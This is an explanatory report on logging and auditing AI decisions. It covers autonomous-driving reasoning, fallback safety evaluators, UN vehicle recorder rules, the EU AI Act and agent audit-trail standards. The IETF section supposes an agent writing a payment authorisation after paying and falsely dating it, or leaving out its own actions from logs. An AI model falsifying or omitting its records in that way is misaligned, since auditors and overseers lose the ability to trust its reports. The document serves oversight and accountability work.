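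### When a sentence becomes a decision layer

A sentence that a driving model writes beside an action is only commentary unless the model has to use that sentence to choose the action, which is a requirement for it to be part of a decision layer.

Designs differ in how the written reasoning affects the steering. Manalu and colleagues excluded the driving model OmniDrive from their tests because its planner doesn't use the written reasoning, however accurate it is. Alpamayo's planner receives both the text and the images, so it can follow the text fully, partly or not at all.

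Foutter and colleagues express the strict requirement in terms of probabilities. Alpamayo draws its path *a* from a distribution *p*(*a* | *z*, *o*), which depends on both the final stage of its reasoning, *z*, and the images and other inputs, *o*. In a fully faithful model, the distribution would be *p*(*a* | *z*), so anything in the images that affected the path would first have to appear in the reasoning. An auditor could test this by holding the reasoning fixed and changing the images, which should leave the path unchanged.

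A sentence like "nudge left" isn't enough to steer a car because it doesn't specify how far to move. But a developer could make only the choice of manoeuvre binding. The model would pick from a fixed list, such as "stop at the line" or "keep lane", and ordinary code would reject any path that didn't fit. If the model picked "stop at the line", the code would accept only paths that end before the line. The choice of manoeuvre would be a learned judgment, and the code would be a decision layer that an auditor could replay. The record wouldn't explain why the model chose to stop, but it would show that the choice restricted what the car did.

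Making text binding also makes its errors more dangerous, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. The car hit the simulated pedestrians because the false text influenced its driving. Making the text binding only when it calls for caution could limit this danger. "Stop" would then prevent the car from driving on, but "the road is clear" could never cancel braking for something the cameras or other sensors had detected. This would cause more unnecessary stops, since Alpamayo 1.5 sometimes wrote about obstacles that didn't exist.

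### Nvidia's second driving system

Nvidia puts a safety check outside Alpamayo. TechInformed reports that the company runs Alpamayo in parallel with a more traditional stack based on rules. Huang said that a "policy and safety evaluator" switches the car to this "simpler, safer guardrail system" when confidence is low. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes Nvidia's design in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end system paired with a "classical safety stack" that backs up sensing, planning and execution.

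Neither account lists the rules, gives the confidence level that triggers a switch, or explains how the software calculates confidence. The switch resembles the refund agent's confidence threshold, except that the fallback is another program instead of a person. If the evaluator applies a written threshold, it is a decision layer, and an auditor can replay the switch from the stored confidence. But the confidence may well be a learned judgment, in which case a model that is confidently wrong could keep control.

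A useful log would record which system was driving at each moment, the evaluator's inputs and result, and the path each system planned. After a crash, an auditor could see whether the rules-based system would have braked while Alpamayo was in control. That comparison would be stronger evidence about the evaluator's decision than the reason Alpamayo wrote, because the evaluator determined which path the car followed.

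## What laws and standards require to be recorded

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, already requires some cars to record whether the software or the driver was in control. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself on a motorway or similar road. Each car needs a *data storage system for automated driving*, a recorder that adds an entry for any of 11 kinds of event:

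- The driver or the software switches the system on or off (two kinds).
- The system asks the driver to take over, or reduces or suppresses the driver's input (two kinds).
- An emergency manoeuvre starts or ends (two kinds).
- The car detects a collision, or its ordinary crash recorder triggers (two kinds).
- The system starts bringing the car to a safe stop by itself.
- The lane-keeping system or the vehicle fails severely (two kinds).

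Later amendments added lane changes to the events that must be recorded. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to one second, and an investigator must be able to identify the software version. A note in the regulation recommends room for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. Once the storage is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. National law determines whether police, insurers or courts may read them.

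Some entries include a reason from a fixed list. For a takeover request, the reason might be that the driver has unfastened the seat belt or seems unavailable. A trained model may well make the "driver unavailable" judgment from images taken by a camera facing the driver, but the regulation doesn't require the recorder to keep those images.

### What Regulation 157 would have kept in Tempe

The regulation didn't apply to Uber's test car, but the Tempe timeline shows what such a recorder leaves out.

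| Seconds from impact | In Uber's record | Entry under Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|
| −5.6 to −1.5 | Changing labels, predicted paths, a plan to steer around the object | None |
| −1.2 | Software withholds braking for one second | None, because no emergency manoeuvre starts |
| −0.2 | Alert sounds; plan to slow gradually | Probably a takeover request |
| −0.02 | Operator takes the wheel | Driver override by steering |
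| 0 | Car hits Herzberg | Collision, if the software detects it |
| +0.7 | Operator brakes | Probably none, because the system is already off |

The three entries would have shown that the software was in control until just before the impact. They would not have included the labels, the predicted paths, or the rule that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so nobody could have used them to work out what Uber needed to fix.

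The car's ordinary crash recorder might not have helped either. These recorders typically trigger when a car's speed changes by 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, or when an airbag goes off. A two-tonne car that hits a 70-kilogram person at 39 mph loses only about 2 km/h.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a model for countries to write into their own law, while UN Regulation 185 lets countries that apply it approve vehicles under common rules. According to the European Commission (2025), a new UN regulation enters into force unless enough countries object within six months of notification, so Regulation 185 can't take effect before late December 2026. CLEPA, the association of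 European car-parts suppliers, expects implementation around late 2026 or early 2027 (*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework*, 2026).

The new recorder stores a list of events. *Preparing for UN ADS regulation*, from the British transport research company TRL, explains that a triggering event also starts a detailed recording over time, so that regulators can compare what the system did with what it should have done. A correction to the draft, listed by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it.

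In Tempe, that window would have covered all 5.6 seconds of changing labels. But the video from the car showed Herzberg for only about the last two seconds, so someone with only the video might have concluded that the software couldn't have detected her earlier. In the Cruise crash, a window around the first impact would have shown the car driving off with the woman underneath, but would have ended 1.8 seconds before the final stop.

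Images can't replace a record of what the software detected. In February 2026, the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain proposed changes to the draft's provisions on "detected objects", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026). An auditor should check these provisions in the adopted text. A recorder that stored only an object's position would have shown that Uber's software had detected something, but it would also have needed to store the object's label to show why the software kept changing its prediction.

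### The AI Act's logs

The EU's AI Act covers far more kinds of system than the UN rules but mostly doesn't specify what the log must contain. Its logging duties apply to *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness (Annex III), or because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device (Annex I). The shop's refund agent is almost certainly in neither group.

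The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, and monitoring its operation. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops or sells the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If a rejected job applicant complains in the seventh month, both may already have lawfully deleted the relevant logs.

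None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun. Systems on the market by the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model, so a bank could start using an older credit-scoring product in 2029 without being subject to these logging duties.

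The Act doesn't list the events that most systems must record, and the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd. The required fields for those systems are in *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The table compares what each regime requires with the decision record from the refund example.

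| Field | UN Regulation 157 | AI Act, most high-risk systems | AI Act, remote biometric identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Each event, to one second | Not specified | Start and end of each use |
| Inputs | Not required | Not specified | Inputs that led to a match, and the database searched |
| Learned judgment | Only where it is a listed event or reason | Not specified | No score required |
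| Rule applied | Not required | Not specified | Not listed |
| Reason | A category, for some events | Not specified | Not listed |
| Action | Listed events only | Not specified | Not listed |
| Software version | Required | Not specified | Not listed |
| People who checked the result | Not required | Not specified | Required |

Even the biometric list doesn't include the similarity score or the threshold for a match, and it requires the input only when the search found a match. An auditor can use these records to look for people the system wrongly matched, but not for people it missed.

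A company may still have to keep logs where the requirement is "Not specified". A bank, for example, could hardly monitor a credit model without recording its scores. Article 86 also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But a company could write that explanation after a complaint, so the article doesn't ensure that the company logs a reason at the time of the decision.

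Article 12 might have preserved the Tempe labels, depending on how one reads "relevant". An auditor would argue that repeated label changes within four seconds help identify a risk. But before the crash, Uber didn't recognise the danger of the rule that reset an object's history, so it might have logged only collisions and emergency braking.

The question is also hypothetical because cars belong to a group of products in Annex I that are mostly not directly subject to the Act. According to the European Parliament and Council, the separate laws on those products will eventually include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, including Article 12. The Omnibus moved machinery, which includes many industrial robots, into this group. The European Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, including the duty to keep logs, in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028.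 These requirements could be stricter than the draft standard for an ethical black box, which makes recording a robot's decisions optional.

### What happened and why

Voluntary standards for software agents are more specific. *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, sets out four levels of logging.

| Tier | What the company keeps | Suggested use |
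|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic security events, and a document justifying the lack of other logs | Low-stakes work that people review |
| 1 | Prompts, data sources, tool calls, times and outcomes | Moderate stakes, testing |
| 2 | Tier 1, plus reasoning written before each tool call | Decisions that affect customers, regulated work |
| 3 | Tiers 1 and 2, plus full context, decision logic and protection against tampering | High-risk transactions, fully autonomous systems |

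Tier 1 is meant to show what happened, and Tier 2 adds why. That division suits an agent whose model chooses its own actions, but Tier 2 records the model's stated reason, which may not be what led to the action. Recording the reason before the tool call does allow an intervention test. FINOS warns that some model providers hide part of the reasoning, which rules out full Tier 3 compliance.

When an agent has a rule engine, a simpler record can explain more. If the shop adds the rule's version and input values to a Tier 1 log, an auditor can replay the £480 payment decision without a generated explanation. The auditor still could not be certain why the model reported damage, but that is also true under Tier 2.

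FINOS considers Tier 1 insufficient for high-risk systems under Article 12. That seems stricter than the article itself, which requires recording relevant events and doesn't mention reasoning. FINOS's point about independence is more convincing, because a log that only the company can produce and vouch for may satisfy the article but be of little use to anyone checking the company.

### An individual's draft for agent logs

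*Agent Audit Trail*, the individual's draft on the IETF site, requires a record of the agent's identity and version, the time, the type of action and the outcome. For a decision, it also requires only a category such as "approve". The model's name, its confidence, the rule and a hash of the reasoning are optional. The shop's log could therefore comply without showing that the model had reported damage or that refund rule 7 had applied.

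The IETF draft's August 2026 revision requires high-risk systems to log the authorisation before any payment and expects them to log the result afterwards. An agent could still write both entries after paying and falsely label the first as written beforehand. An auditor can detect this by comparing the bank's payment time with a timestamp from an outside authority, but the draft makes that timestamp optional. The revision also recommends that a separate component write the logs for agents above the two lowest trust levels, which makes it harder for an agent to leave out its own actions.

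The format bars raw inputs and outputs from the log, so companies that want the originals have to keep them in a separate system. The hashes in the log protect privacy less than they seem to, because anyone can hash a list of guesses and look for a match. If the only unknown value in a tool call is a refund amount of up to £500, there are 50,000 possibilities, and a computer can try them all in well under a second.

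When someone exercises their right to have personal data erased, the company replaces the log entry's content with a note of the deletion and keeps the old hash, so the rest of the chain can still be verified. An auditor who finds such a note should ask to see the erasure request, since a company could delete an embarrassing entry the same way.

The draft isn't a reliable guide to the AI Act. Its August revision still gives August 2026 as the date for the logging duties, and it cites Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26 for the six-month minimum for keeping logs.

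### How much to keep

Privacy is the best argument for short logs. The UN regulation on ordinary crash recorders, published on EUR-Lex, leaves out the driver's details, the car's location and identification number, and the date and time of the crash. Criminals can also steal a log of prompts and photos. FINOS therefore recommends Tier 0 where the risk of a leak outweighs the value of an audit.

Cost is a weaker argument against logging when the log holds readable values instead of generated explanations. Suppose a car tracks 50 objects and records each one's label, position and predicted path ten times a second, using 100 bytes each time. Fourteen seconds of these records take up 0.7 megabytes, less than many photos. Generated reasoning costs more because the company pays for every word the model writes, and raw sensor data takes up far more space.

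Companies also want to protect trade secrets, as Cruise did when it redacted its crash report. This is mainly a reason to limit who reads a record, since a company can store its rules and show them to a regulator in confidence. A company may still prefer not to create a record that a court could later use against it, which is a reason for the law to require one.

The case for fuller logs is strongest where software doesn't detect its own mistakes, because an auditor then needs records of ordinary decisions to find them. When Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, they usually hit nothing and had no reason to brake hard, so a recorder triggered only by a collision or an emergency manoeuvre would have stored nothing about the decision. The shop's software would likewise process a refund for an undamaged coffee machine as a routine event.

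A company can keep different parts of a record for different lengths of time. The shop could delete customers' photos once the complaint period ends, but keep the damage judgment, confidence, rule version and payment for several years. An auditor could still replay old refunds and compare approval rates after a model update, but could no longer check whether a photo showed a crack.
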